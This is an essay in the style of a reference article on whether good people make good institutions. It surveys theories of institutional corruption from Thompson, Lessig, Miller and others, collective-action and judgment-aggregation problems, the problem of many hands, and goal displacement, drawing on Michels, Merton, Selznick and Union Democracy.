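# Whether good people make good institutions, and how well-meaning organisations become corrupt

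## What makes an institution good or corrupt?

Whether good people make good institutions is a question in political philosophy, law and the study of organisations. Many people assume that honest and capable leaders will make a hospital, a church or a parliament serve its purpose, and that if it goes wrong, somebody inside must be to blame. This assumption matters most after a scandal, when people who hold it look for the culprits and replace them, while people who doubt it look at the rules, the money and the incentives, and expect the replacements to do no better.

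According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Corruption*, Plato, Aristotle, Machiavelli, Hobbes and Montesquieu all wrote about corruption, by which they largely meant rule in the interest of the rulers or of a faction instead of the common good. A common modern definition, "abuse of public office for private gain", is narrower and focuses on a single office-holder. It also excludes clear cases of corruption. A boxer who takes money to lose a fight holds no public office, and a police officer who fabricates evidence out of a misplaced sense of justice gains nothing for himself. Scholars have not agreed on a replacement. *Defining Corruption in Context* (2025) proposes another definition, which has four dimensions.

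### Institutions, organisations and three senses of "good"

An institution, such as marriage or competitive elections, is a lasting set of rules, roles and norms that organises how people act together. An organisation is a body with members, offices and a purpose, such as a church, hospital, firm or ministry, and it works through institutions. A hospital, for example, relies on rules of triage, the role of the ward nurse, and norms about admitting errors. Writers on corruption often use "institution" for both. In *On corrupt institutions*, the philosopher David Mitchell (2024) applies the word mainly to bodies whose members hold roles, such as the US Congress or a police force, but notes that people also call practices such as punishment and pancake racing institutions. The distinction still matters because an organisation's rules can stay in place when its members change.

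Someone who calls an institution good may mean that its aims are good, that its members behave well, or that its results are good. An institution can be good in one of these ways and bad in another. A police officer who fabricates evidence for a good aim still behaves badly, which philosophers call noble-cause corruption. A criminal gang may get excellent results by its own standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a court system whose budget shrinks over decades. The magistrates become fewer and less well trained, the caseload grows and the judgments get worse, all too slowly for anyone to notice. The courts still aim at justice and every magistrate works honestly, but the results are poor.

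"Good people" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean people with general human virtues, such as compassion, or people with the virtues of a particular role, such as impartiality in a judge or objectivity in a journalist. A corrupt police officer may be a good father and husband. So an organisation can recruit people who are good in their private lives and still lack the virtues that its roles require.

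### Corruption without a bribe

Individual corruption is a member's misuse of a position for gain, as when an official takes a bribe. Institutional corruption occurs when an institution's own workings undermine its proper purpose, whether or not any member breaks a rule. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (2018), in *Theories of Institutional Corruption*, traces this contrast to his own 1990s work on the US Congress. His model case was the Keating Five, five US senators who took campaign money from Charles Keating, a savings-and-loan businessman, and intervened with a regulator on his behalf. Keating wanted the regulator to leave the assets of one of his companies alone. Voters expect senators to raise campaign money and help constituents, and at least some of the five do not seem to have had a bribe-taker's motives. Thompson thinks such conduct can still damage democracy at least as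 much as bribery does.

Thompson compares individual and institutional corruption on three points: the official's gain, the advantage the official gives in return, and the link between them. A bribe enriches the official and does nothing for the office, whereas politicians need campaign contributions to do their job. A bribe usually buys an act, such as a tax break, while a contribution tends to buy access, meaning a better chance than other citizens have to press a case. The link matters most for the question of whether good people make good institutions. Proving individual corruption requires showing that the official knew, or should have known, that the gain was payment for the favour. For institutional corruption, it is enough to show that officials took the gain and gave the advantage under conditions that tend to subvert the institution's legitimate procedures, whatever their motive.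 Real cases often mix these features, so Thompson describes corruption as more or less institutional.

In *Two Concepts of Corruption*, Thompson distinguishes institutional from individual corruption by whether the benefit helps the institution do its work. In institutional corruption it does, which is why this kind is so hard to remove. A legislature can ban bribes and lose nothing, but it cannot simply ban the money that pays for campaigns without a better source to replace it. Thompson sees the same difficulty in drug research and auditing. Drug research needs funding, though not necessarily straight from drug companies. Auditors need fees, but a firm that relies wholly on the company it audits is poorly placed to find fault with it.

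The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig also leaves motive out, but he wants a criterion that is easier to detect than a tendency to subvert procedures. In *Institutional Corruption Defined* (2013) he compares an institution to a compass. A nearby magnet pulls the needle away from north, though nothing in the compass has broken. In an institution the magnet is an influence that is "systemic and strategic", meaning that it is regular and predictable and that others use it to cause the deviation. Laziness therefore does not count, however much damage it does. Money is the most common such influence, though ideology among judges could be another. The influence may be entirely legal. It corrupts if it diverts the institution from its purpose or makes that purpose harder to achieve, including by weakening public trust where the institution needs it.

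### The donor example

Lessig (2013), in *Institutional Corruptions*, applies the idea to Congress through an imaginary country called Lesterland. It resembles the United States except that it holds two elections. In the first, only people named Lester vote, about 145,000 people or 0.05 per cent of the population. Candidates who do very well among the Lesters may then run in the general election, where every adult citizen can vote. The people still make the final choice, but every candidate has a reason to please the Lesters discreetly and little reason to attack the rule that gives the Lesters their power.

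Lessig argues that the United States works in the same way, with campaign donors in place of the Lesters. By his figures, 0.26 per cent of Americans gave more than $200 to a congressional campaign in 2010, and 0.05 per cent gave the legal maximum to any candidate. Candidates cannot compete unless enough of this small group funds them. Yet the *Federalist Papers*, the essays in defence of the US Constitution, describe a branch of Congress "dependent upon the People alone". Legislators now depend on both the people and the funders, and the funders do not represent the people. Lessig calls this dependence corruption, even if nobody takes a bribe, and locates it in the legislature as a whole. Once the conflicting dependence exists, he writes, "even perfectly benign behavior within it is part of this corruption".

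How tightly donors control the first stage is debatable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites candidates such as Bernie Sanders, who relied on small donations from a very large number of people, as a complication for Lessig's account but not a refutation of it.

It is harder to say why this dependence is corrupt when others are not. Suppose a large union turns out its members to vote for candidates who score at least 90 per cent on its scorecard, and a business association directs campaign money to candidates who score at least 90 per cent on its own scorecard. In both cases, a politician who votes to keep up her score is bending to a particular interest. Lessig thinks that under Thompson's standard, which is that legislators should decide on the merits, either both cases are corrupt or neither is. His own standard distinguishes them because the union delivers votes, which every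 adult citizen has, while the association delivers money on a scale that most citizens could never match.

Thompson grants that Lessig's test is simpler but objects that it leaves out a good deal. A lobbyist who travels and socialises with a legislator may have access that other citizens lack, even if he gives nothing to her campaign and she therefore does not depend on him. This emphasis on access fits studies of campaign money, which have generally found no significant correlation between contributions and roll-call votes but have found that big contributors get more access. Lessig also draws on these studies, which rule out a crude version of his argument in which donors buy votes one at a time. If money changes what Congress does, it probably does so before any vote, by affecting who can afford to run, how members spend their time and which subjects reach the agenda.

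### Miller and the good an institution exists to provide

Lessig's definition applies to institutions whatever their purpose. He writes that one could speak of the institutional corruption of the Mafia as well as of the Church, and that the *Washington Post* "corrupted" the Nixon presidency, quite justifiably, by weakening its effectiveness and public trust in it. The philosopher Seumas Miller rejects this neutrality. He argues that an institution exists to provide some collective good, as universities exist to discover and pass on knowledge, and that corruption is damage to an institution that was once legitimate. On this account the Mafia can't be corrupted, because it was never legitimate. The two accounts also differ on a university that decides to put profit before teaching. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading of Lessig, such a university has merely changed its priorities,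 as a shop may, whereas for Miller it has given up the good that justified it.

Miller's formal definition has two parts. An act of institutional corruption must undermine an institution's processes or purpose, or belong to a kind of act that tends to do so, or else help to spoil the character of someone who holds a role there. In addition, someone must be answerable for it. Either the person who acted used the opportunities of a role in the institution and intended, foresaw or should have foreseen the damage, or the role-holder whom the act corrupted could have avoided it. Hence Miller's verdict on the underfunded courts. If nobody could have known or done anything, the decline is corrosion and not corruption. If the magistrates came to see what was happening, could have obtained more resources and chose to do nothing, it might become corruption. (Institutional decay, in which members lose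 the motivation to follow the rules and serve the purpose, is a further way to decline.)

This works well for hospitals and universities, whose general purposes few people dispute, but less well for legislatures. Thompson objects that the purposes of government are many and contested, and that citizens can settle them only through a legitimate process. If money has distorted that process, appealing to the purposes it produced assumes the legitimacy that is in dispute. Miller answers that governments exist largely to ensure that other institutions fulfil their own purposes, for instance that markets operate fairly and efficiently. That gives critics a standard for judging a government, but it also shifts much of the dispute to what markets, schools and courts are for.

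Miller and Thompson also disagree about ordinary bribery once it becomes widespread. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some police stations in parts of India amount to extortion agencies, where business people pay for protection and truck drivers pay to get through checkpoints. Thompson's scheme classes this as individual corruption because the gain is personal. Miller counts it as institutional because it undermines impartial policing and public trust in the police. Miller's view seems stronger here, at least in the sense that a force where bribery is routine has a problem beyond the guilt of individual officers.

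### Who benefits, and whether members collude

In *Corrupt Organizations or Organizations of Corrupt Individuals* (2008), the management scholars Pinto, Leana and Pil classify corruption by whether it benefits the individual or the organisation, and by whether one person acts alone or several act together. They use these distinctions to identify two ways in which an organisation as a whole can be corrupt.

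In an organisation of corrupt individuals, a significant proportion of members act corruptly, mainly for their own benefit and usually at the organisation's expense. They may or may not collude. The corruption grows from the bottom up, as in a police department where it becomes so common among individual officers that the department itself can be called corrupt. In a corrupt organisation, a group acts corruptly together for the organisation's benefit, usually under the direction of senior managers. Pinto and colleagues mention Enron, the American energy company, and the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert, where wrongdoing spread through much of each firm. Managers in such a firm may profit through bonuses and share options, but the firm is the direct and primary beneficiary.

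A few thieves do not make an organisation of corrupt individuals, and Pinto and colleagues doubt that any fixed percentage could mark the threshold. They offer three signs that an organisation has crossed it:

- Investigators find it hard to say which parts of the organisation are corrupt, because the conduct is covert and widespread.
- Even where they can identify those parts, so many people are involved that the organisation could hardly dismiss them all.
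- If it did dismiss them, the corruption would probably return unless someone found and corrected the internal processes that let it spread.

The last of these is a prediction, and the surest way to confirm it is to dismiss people and see the trouble return. None of the three applies to a corrupt organisation, which needs no critical mass. An organisation becomes one when it moves from legal to illegal conduct, which takes only a single well-defined group acting on its behalf.

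The distinction matters in practice because an employer has strong reason to stop staff from padding their expenses but may have much less reason to stop them from bribing a customer. Pinto and colleagues also warn that trying to control one form of corruption may unwittingly produce the other. But both of their types involve wrongdoers, and usually lawbreakers, so neither fits the donor example, in which every member may obey the law.

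### Can an institution be corrupt when no member is at fault?

Lessig says that an institution can be corrupt even if no one in it is, because "perfectly decent souls" can produce harm while intending the best for everyone. The philosophers Maria Paola Ferretti and Emanuela Ceva disagree. Ferretti, whom Thompson quotes, traces institutional corruption in every case to "the culpable corrupt behavior of individual agents". In their book *Political Corruption* (2021), she and Ceva argue that "there is no institution beyond the officeholders' interrelated actions", so if an institution is corrupt, the corruption must lie somewhere in what its office-holders do. This may not follow as directly as it seems to, since related actions can add up to something that none of the actors wants, as when a group reaches a decision that no member supports.

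Ceva and Ferretti consider an act corrupt if a public official does it in her official capacity and for an agenda whose rationale she could not justify by the mandate that gives her office its powers. An act can therefore be corrupt because of the reason for it, even when the act itself looks proper. Mitchell illustrates the general point with a judge who takes a bribe to acquit a defendant whom a careful reading of the evidence would have cleared anyway. For Ceva and Ferretti, the wrong is a failure of accountability among office-holders, who owe one another an account of how they use their powers. Critics find this too inward-looking. When a teacher gives high marks in return for sexual favours, Ceva and Ferretti place the corruption in the injustice to her colleagues, whereas most people would look first to the students.

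A legislator might raise her money lawfully and then see donors ahead of other constituents, or drop a bill because it would annoy them. Lessig would call her legislature corrupt because of its dependence on donors. Ceva and Ferretti can reach the same verdict without a bribe, since she uses the powers of her office to fund her next campaign, a purpose her mandate does not cover. Their theory handles this version of the example at least as well as his, and it also explains what she did wrong.

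The result changes if the money affects who wins office rather than how the winners vote. Thompson notes that most contributors give to politicians who already support their positions. Suppose every winner votes on sincere conviction and does no favours for donors. The donors have still decided which convictions get a hearing, just as the Lesters do, so Lessig would still call the legislature corrupt. But no official has misused a power, and the donors hold no office, which seems to put them outside Ceva and Ferretti's theory. Ceva and Ferretti would have to say either that the legislature suffers from some injustice other than corruption, or that its members are at fault for leaving the rules as they are.

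Lessig accepts a version of that second answer. He writes that a member of Congress does no wrong by raising campaign money, but is at fault because she "doesn't work to change the corruption". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this admission to argue against him. Legislators can have a duty to change the system only if they know about it and their part in it, and they could jointly pass a law to restrict contributions. Each therefore has a share, perhaps a small one, of a joint responsibility. This is a convincing objection to the claim that nobody in the real Congress is at fault.

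It does not refute the general claim, however. A legislator who proposes reform every year and loses the vote has done all she reasonably can, yet her legislature depends on its donors as much as ever. Thompson observes that if she alone gives up fundraising, she is less likely to win re-election. Even if all the members voted for reform and a court struck it down each time, candidates would still need the donors, and none of the members would be to blame. Miller would presumably call this corrosion and Lessig would still call it corruption, though in this case they agree about what is happening.

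Mitchell suggests distinguishing corrupted institutions from corrupt ones. Cheating by athletes may have corrupted the 2012 London Olympics, he writes, without making the Games corrupt. Congress, as Lessig describes it, is corrupted in the same way, because an influence has made it less fit for its purpose. Mitchell reserves "corrupt" for an institution whose rules persist because they improperly serve someone's private gain, such as a parliamentary pay committee whose rules let members secure exorbitant salaries for themselves. Such a committee does involve corrupt motives, so Ceva and Ferretti are right about this sense of the word, although an official who follows its rules simply because they are the rules may be innocent.

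Replacing every member of Congress with someone more scrupulous would not end their dependence on donors, because the new members would need money from the same small group to keep their seats.

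## Can people who all stay good still run a bad institution?

In the donor example the trouble comes from outside, as money that candidates cannot do without. An institution can also go wrong with no such influence, and with members who remain as honest and considerate as they were on the day they joined. People who find this surprising are probably relying on an argument like the following:

1. The members of the institution are good.
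2. The institution's conduct is the sum of its members' conduct.
3. Therefore the institution is good.

If premise 1 is true and stays true, the conclusion depends on premise 2. On one reading, premise 2 is close to a truism, since a hospital does nothing unless somebody in it does something. Ceva and Ferretti's remark that there is no institution beyond its office-holders' interrelated actions is true in this sense. But the conclusion requires the stronger claim that if every member acts well, their combined actions will be good too. This is false for more than one reason.

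### Parents who each put their own child first

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagines two parents who cannot communicate. Each can either benefit their own child or give the other's child a somewhat larger benefit. Parfit only ranks the outcomes, but for illustration, suppose the parents, Anna and Ben, can each give 1 unit of benefit to their own child or 2 units to the other's.

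| | Ben helps his own child | Ben helps Anna's child |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna helps her own child** | Anna's child 1, Ben's child 1 | Anna's child 3, Ben's child 0 |
| **Anna helps Ben's child** | Anna's child 0, Ben's child 3 | Anna's child 2, Ben's child 2 |

If Ben helps his own child, Anna's child gets 1 unit with Anna's help and nothing without it. If Ben helps Anna's child, that child gets 3 units with Anna's help and 2 without it. So whatever Ben does, Anna's child gets 1 more unit if Anna helps her own child, which ordinary morality allows and even expects of a parent. Ben is in the same position. Both therefore help their own child, and each child gets 1 unit, when each would have got 2 if the parents had helped each other's child.

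This case has the same structure as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two self-interested people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. Anna and Ben are not selfish, but Parfit writes that "the problem comes from the giving of priority", whether people give priority to themselves or to somebody else. He calls ordinary morality "directly collectively self-defeating" in such cases because, if everyone succeeds in following it, everyone achieves their own moral aims less well.

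Parfit thinks that cases with only two parents are unlikely, but that versions with many people are common. They can arise wherever people have special obligations, for instance to pupils, patients, clients or constituents. A consultant who keeps a bed free in case one of her own patients gets worse is being a good doctor. If every consultant in the hospital does the same, all their patients may wait longer.

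Parfit's remedy is to revise ordinary morality for these cases, so that ideally nobody gives priority to their own. If some people won't cooperate, each person should still do so as long as enough others will. Suppose ten parents each have 1 unit of money, which they can spend on their own child or pay into a fund that doubles the money and divides it equally among all ten children. If nobody pays in, every child gets 1 unit. If six parents pay in, their children get 1.2 units each. With fewer than six contributors, the contributors' children do no better than if nobody had paid. Parfit would therefore have each parent pay in if they expect at least six contributors in total. But any one of the six could have given her own child 2 units by keeping her money. Love for her child would not lead her to contribute, so she needs a moral view about what all the parents should do.

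Anna and Ben fall short of being good only if "good" means "completely impartial", which is not what most people mean when they say that a hospital has good staff. A parent who cared equally about all children would have helped the other's child, and two such parents would have got the better result. Parfit agrees that a morality which gives everyone the same aims cannot produce these dilemmas, but he thinks it better on the whole that parents love their own children, even when this does great harm. He imagines two strangers who each have four children in mortal danger. Each parent can save either one of their own children or three of the other's. If both act out of love, two children live instead of six. An organisation could avoid the problem by recruiting only people with no special loyalties, but few patients would want a doctor like that.

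### Three honest votes and an incoherent verdict

Unlike Anna and Ben, the members of a committee can talk to each other, but they may still reach a collective position that none of them would defend. For example, a panel of three might have to decide whether to dismiss a police officer accused of striking a prisoner. Under its rules, it should dismiss him if and only if he did it and the act was a serious breach of duty.

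| | Did he do it? | Was it a serious breach? | Should he be dismissed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Member A** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Member B** | Yes | No | No |
| **Member C** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

All three panel members are honest and apply the rule correctly. If they vote only on dismissal, the officer keeps his job by two votes to one. If they vote on the two underlying questions and then apply the rule, he loses it. If they vote on all three questions, the panel finds that he struck the prisoner and that this was a serious breach, but keeps him on against its own rule. The prisoner could reasonably ask why, and the panel would have no explanation to give, although each member could explain their own votes.

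*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) discusses a court with the same pattern of votes and calls the general problem the discursive dilemma. In another of its examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device, such as a guard against electrocution. Two of them think the danger is serious, two think the device would work, and two think the loss of pay is bearable. But each employee rejects a different one of these claims, so all three vote against the purchase.

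A different voting system would not necessarily help. List and Pettit consider any procedure that turns the judgments of individual members into a judgment of the group, and set three conditions:

- Universal domain: the procedure must work for every possible combination of individual views, provided that each member's own views are complete and logically coherent.
- Anonymity: it must give no member special weight.
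- Systematicity: it must treat all questions alike, so that if the members vote in the same way on two questions, the group gives the same answer to both.

They prove that no procedure that meets all three conditions can guarantee that the group's judgments will be complete and consistent and will include whatever follows from them. This holds for any group of two or more people that has to judge two independent claims and whether both are true.

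In practice, groups give up one of these demands. The dismissal panel could keep talking in the hope that its members' views will converge, though they may not. It could let the chair decide, leaving the other two members without a say. It could vote on the underlying questions and accept what follows, and so dismiss a man whom two of its three members would keep. Or it could require more than a simple majority. With three questions, List and Pettit's formula requires more than two-thirds, which on a panel of three means everyone, so this panel would decide nothing.

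Inconsistency hardly makes a panel wicked, and the problem arises only when different people form the majority on different questions. It can become more serious when the votes are months apart. List and Pettit mention a political party that votes in January to cut taxes, votes in June to spend more on defence, and must decide in September whether to cut other spending. If the votes fall as they did on the dismissal panel, the party will reject those cuts. It will then have made promises it cannot keep without borrowing, even though every member voted for a consistent programme.

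### Many hands

In a large organisation, most people see only their own part of the work. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) called the result "the problem of many hands": so many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it.

In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) applies the idea to the April 2010 explosion of a deep-water drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, which killed 11 workers and released nearly five million barrels of oil. Managers had let engineers use riskier pipes than the company's own standards allowed. Supervisors had ignored early warnings about key equipment, and when the rig exploded the workers did not know who was in charge. Thompson argues that even if investigators traced every such mistake to the person who made it, the damage would still be greater than those people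 could fairly be blamed for.

But these people were not all blameless, and Thompson insists that investigators can find individual fault far more often than they suppose. He rejects the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" because it would clear everyone involved. An executive who did not know what his staff were doing is still at fault if he should have known that such mistakes were likely. Thompson also criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for declining to blame individuals and citing general causes such as a "failure of imagination". Richard Clarke, a counterterrorism adviser, complained that he had less access to the president under George W. Bush than under Bill Clinton. That could have been negligence by his superiors or a defect in the structure, and nobody can tell which without finding out who decided what. People who say that an organisation's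 staff were good and only its structure was bad may therefore not have investigated far enough.

The philosopher Christian List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, thinks that most or even all members of an organisation can act reasonably in their circumstances and still cause serious harm together. He discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that sank in 1987 while sailing from Zeebrugge to Dover, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found the operating company extremely sloppy about safety, but the courts found nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the deaths. Someone who believes that only individuals can be responsible would accept that there was no more responsibility to assign. List himself argues that a suitably organised company can be responsible in its own right, although he warns that an uncomfortable gap in responsibility does not prove that a company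 can bear the remainder. On both views, a company can cause more harm than its members' wrongdoing accounts for.

The ferry company's staff were probably not all blameless either. In *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003), the political theorist Iris Marion Young describes a case in which the people involved do seem blameless. Sandy, a single mother of two, works as a sales clerk in a suburban shopping mall. A developer buys her run-down building to convert it into condominiums. A letting agent goes out of his way to help her find a flat nearer the mall, but most homes there are single-family houses and the few flats are very expensive. The wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. After two months she settles for a one-bedroom flat 45 minutes' drive from work and spends her savings on the down payment for a car. Then she learns that she must deposit three months'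 rent, as most landlords require. She can't afford it, and she may become homeless.

The developer, the landlords, the planners and the agent have all acted normally and within accepted rules. Young calls Sandy's situation a structural injustice. In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), she uses the term for cases where many people, each pursuing their own goals within accepted rules, together leave whole categories of people at risk of domination or deprivation while others benefit. Her example there is the clothing industry, in which an American retailer buys through an importer, who buys from an exporter in the Philippines, who hires a contractor, who hires small factories, which may send work out to people's homes. This case is less clear than Sandy's because some factory bosses harass and underpay their workers and are plainly to blame. But even they work on thin margins and under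 pressure from firms higher in the chain.

A housing market is an institution but not an organisation, and nobody manages it, so Sandy's story is weak evidence about how well good managers could coordinate their staff. Councillors could also still be to blame if they knew that their planning rules produced cases like Sandy's and could have changed those rules. Young thinks everyone who contributes to the process shares a responsibility to help change it, which she distinguishes from guilt.

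In *Is Purely Structural Wrong an Illusion?*, the philosopher David Estlund (2025) asks whether there can be a wrong without a wrongdoer. If there cannot, "injustice" may be the wrong word for Sandy's position, just as Lessig's critics think "corruption" is the wrong word for a legislature whose members are blameless. The housing market's results would still be bad, for her and in general, even if nobody in it behaved badly.

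### Niebuhr's stronger claim

In all these cases, a particular feature of their situation leads good people to a bad result. The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr went further in *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932), arguing that groups, especially nations, classes and races, are regularly less moral than their individual members.

Niebuhr gave several reasons why groups behave less morally than individuals. A person can step back from her own interests and sympathise with someone she meets, whereas a group is much less able to criticise itself and rarely understands the needs of outsiders. Individuals' selfish impulses also grow stronger when they combine in a common cause. A patriot who sacrifices his own interests for his country is acting generously, but the country may use his sacrifice to dominate its neighbours, and his devotion makes him less likely to object. Niebuhr concluded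 that education and moral appeals would never be enough to make a privileged group give up its advantages, and that its opponents would have to use some form of power. He thought that Black Americans might win their freedom through non-violent resistance of the kind Gandhi was using in India.

His second reason assumes that the members are partly selfish, so it does not apply to an institution whose members are all good. The argument from patriotism still applies to them, because it assumes only that they are loyal. Niebuhr came to see individuals less favourably, and late in life he accepted a friend's suggestion that a better title for the book would have been *The Not So Moral Man in His Less Moral Communities*.

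Loyalty may also be a less gloomy explanation for what Niebuhr observed. A union official who gives up his members' wages out of generosity to the employer is giving away other people's money. People who act for a group usually have a duty to put it first, so groups may look selfish because their representatives are loyal. This is Parfit's dilemma on a larger scale. He notes that most governments believe they should put their own citizens first, and that if they all do, the citizens of every country may end up worse off.

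Niebuhr's claim also may not extend to every kind of institution. His evidence is historical, mostly examples of conflict between large groups, and a school or hospital has no enemy in the same sense. Some institutions make people behave better than they would alone. Court rules bar a judge from trying her own son, and a tax system can support strangers to whom few taxpayers would have given anything. Liberal Christian critics disliked the book at first, but its reputation rose during the 1930s as readers came to think Niebuhr had foreseen fascism. Fascism is a striking example of what he described, but it can't show that groups in general are worse than their members.

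### Good rulers or good laws?

A much older tradition puts character first. In the *Republic*, Plato has Socrates argue that cities' troubles will not end until philosophers become kings or kings become philosophers. Socrates also says that well-educated citizens can work out most rules about contracts and markets for themselves. He compares legislators who keep amending such rules in a badly governed city to people cutting off the heads of a Hydra. In the *Statesman*, Plato adds that no law can fit every case, and gives the example of a doctor who leaves written instructions before a journey but should be free to change the treatment when he returns.

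Plato did not simply trust good people, however. His rulers train until fifty, own almost no property, and hold their children in common, so that no parent knows which child is theirs. Anna and Ben could not face their dilemma in such a city, because neither could favour a child they could not identify. In the *Laws*, a late work, Plato doubts that anyone can hold unchecked power without abusing it, and recommends the rule of law as second best.

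The third-century BCE Confucian philosopher Xunzi wrote that there are people who create order but no laws that create order. He observed that the archer Yi's methods survived him, but not every generation has a Yi. Because laws cannot apply themselves, he argued, a good person needs only a few, while officials without judgment will apply even a complete code in the wrong order and fail to adapt it when circumstances change. He made the same point about devices meant to guarantee fairness, such as drawing lots or using standard weights, which officials will use to cheat if their ruler is crooked. He did not think that people are born good, and he relied on teachers, ritual and long effort to make them so.

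Han Feizi, by tradition Xunzi's student, replied that a state cannot wait for such people. Sages and tyrants each appear perhaps once in a thousand generations, and almost all rulers fall somewhere between. He compared waiting for a sage to leaving a man to drown in the north while someone fetches an expert swimmer from the far south. An average ruler can keep order if he has clear laws and a secure position. Han Feizi also complained that the state had hundreds of offices and fewer than ten honest men to fill them.

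That complaint may have less force now. Thompson, in *Restoring Responsibility*, thinks that the moral and intellectual quality of officials in many governments is at least as high as it has ever been, and arguably higher. An argument from scarcity also doesn't apply to an institution whose members are all good, but another of Han Feizi's arguments does. In his story, a man from the state of Lu ran away from three battles because nobody would look after his old father if he were killed. Confucius admired his devotion and had him promoted, but Han Feizi concluded that a good son may be a bad subject. An army of such sons would lose the war, which presumably would not make their fathers any safer.

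### Would good people notice and put things right?

A defender of good character can reply that all these examples stop too early. Good people care about results as well as doing their own part, so they will change their institution when they see it failing.

This has considerable merit. Parfit points out that if Anna and Ben could talk, ordinary morality itself would tell each of them to promise to help the other's child, provided the other promises the same. Making that promise would be the best each could do for their own child. Character matters here, because someone who cared only about their own advantage would make the promise and then break it. The dismissal panel could likewise agree, before its next case, to vote only on the underlying questions.

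The problem is harder to fix when nobody sees all of it. The letting agent could see that Sandy was in trouble, and he did what he could, but he had no power over deposits or planning rules. Thompson proposes what he calls design responsibility, in which an organisation gives particular people the job of watching its structure and correcting it, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they fail. These overseers need to be independent and well informed, but he admits that these requirements conflict, since the people who know most about an organisation tend to be its insiders and their friends.

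So a defender has to ask that members do their own jobs honestly and well, that they also look beyond those jobs, and that some of them have the authority to change the rules. Even then they may act too late. Before the 2010 oil spill, a single US agency was responsible for both encouraging offshore drilling and keeping it safe. Some of its top officials were too close to the industry, but Thompson thinks promotion would probably have overshadowed safety even if they had all been honest. Attempts to tighten the agency's safety rules had stalled repeatedly, and the government separated the two tasks only after the rig exploded.

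## Do organisations keep the purpose their founders gave them?

The agency that both promoted and policed offshore drilling had conflicting purposes from the start. Other organisations begin with one clear purpose and lose it later. In what sociologists call goal displacement, a means to the purpose, such as the organisation's rules, income or survival, takes its place. For example, a charity that exists to feed the poor has to raise money, and after some years its staff may judge every plan by how much it raises, even if they all still care about the poor.

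### How a means becomes the purpose

The German sociologist Robert Michels described this process in *Political Parties* (1911). He focused on socialist parties, above all the German Social Democratic Party, to which he had belonged, because they were more committed to democracy than almost any other organisations of their time. He reasoned that if a few leaders controlled even these parties, organisation itself must be the cause.

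Michels argued that hundreds of thousands of members cannot meet to decide how to respond to a bill or an employer, so they appoint people to act for them. These people become full-time officials and learn skills that most members lack, such as drafting laws and running campaigns. They also control the party's newspapers, its funds and the agenda of its congresses. Most members have little time for party business and are grateful to anyone who does it, so they keep re-electing the same leaders and eventually come to depend on them. Michels concluded, "Who says organization, says oligarchy," and called this the iron law of oligarchy.

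Michels argued that the party's purpose changes because its leaders have more to lose than its members. In his words, "from a means, organization becomes an end". A former metalworker who edits a party newspaper would lose his salary and social position if the party collapsed. The German government had banned the party's organisations from 1878 to 1890, and it might do so again if the party called a revolutionary general strike. The leaders therefore avoided such risks, and they could sincerely believe that they were protecting the workers' only weapon.

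In August 1914, after decades of opposing militarism, the party's members of parliament voted to fund the First World War. Many readers took this as proof that Michels was right. But much of the party's membership also supported the war, partly from fear of a Russian invasion, so it is not clear that the leaders were putting the organisation before its members.

In *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), the American sociologist Robert Merton described a form of goal displacement that comes from the training of ordinary officials and does not depend on leaders. An office needs its staff to apply rules reliably, so it teaches them to respect the rules and rewards them for it with promotion and a pension. Over time they come to value the rules for their own sake, and apply them even in cases the rules' writers never imagined. Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot who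 had flown the American explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. The US Department of Labor ruled that Balchen could not become a citizen because his absence on Byrd's expedition had interrupted the required five years of continuous residence in the United States.

Peter Blau, who observed two American government agencies for *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* (1955), agreed that some officials behave like this but doubted Merton's explanation. He thought that officials who felt secure among their colleagues and superiors adapted the rules quite readily, and that those who clung to the rules did so out of anxiety. If Blau was right, stricter supervision would probably make these anxious officials more rigid.

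An organisation's allies can also change its purpose. Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) studies the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public corporation that Congress created in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity and improve farming in a poor part of the American South. The Authority needed local support, so it ran its farm programme through the state agricultural colleges and their network of local advisers. Selznick called this co-optation, by which he meant bringing outsiders into an organisation's decision-making to protect the organisation from them.

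The colleges had close ties with better-off farmers and their lobby, the American Farm Bureau Federation. Once their people ran the farm programme, they used it mainly to help those farmers and gave the region's black colleges almost no part in it. They also set the Authority against another federal agency that was trying to help poor tenants, and persuaded the Authority to stop buying wide strips of land around its reservoirs for public use. In return, the farm lobby defended the Authority in Congress, which helped it keep its dams and its public electricity supply. The directors gave up part of the Authority's purpose to save the rest, and they may have been right that they would otherwise have lost all of it.

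### Exceptions to the iron law

The main objection to Michels is that some organisations don't follow his law. The best-known exception is the International Typographical Union, a North American printers' union that Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied in *Union Democracy* (1956). For decades, two parties had competed for the union's offices, and members had repeatedly voted sitting officers out.

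Lipset and his co-authors attributed this largely to the absence of conditions that Michels's argument relies on. Printers earned good wages, so an officer who lost an election could return to printing without losing much income or status. Many worked at night and spent their free time with other printers in clubs and sports teams, so they knew one another independently of the union's leaders and had practice running clubs and teams themselves. The local branches were also older than the national union and had kept some of their own power.

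The study does not show that most unions could do the same, and its conclusion on that point is rather pessimistic, since few trades are like printing. But it replaces a law with something more useful, two conditions that can change. Leaders are likely to entrench themselves where they would lose a great deal by leaving office and where members know each other only through the organisation.

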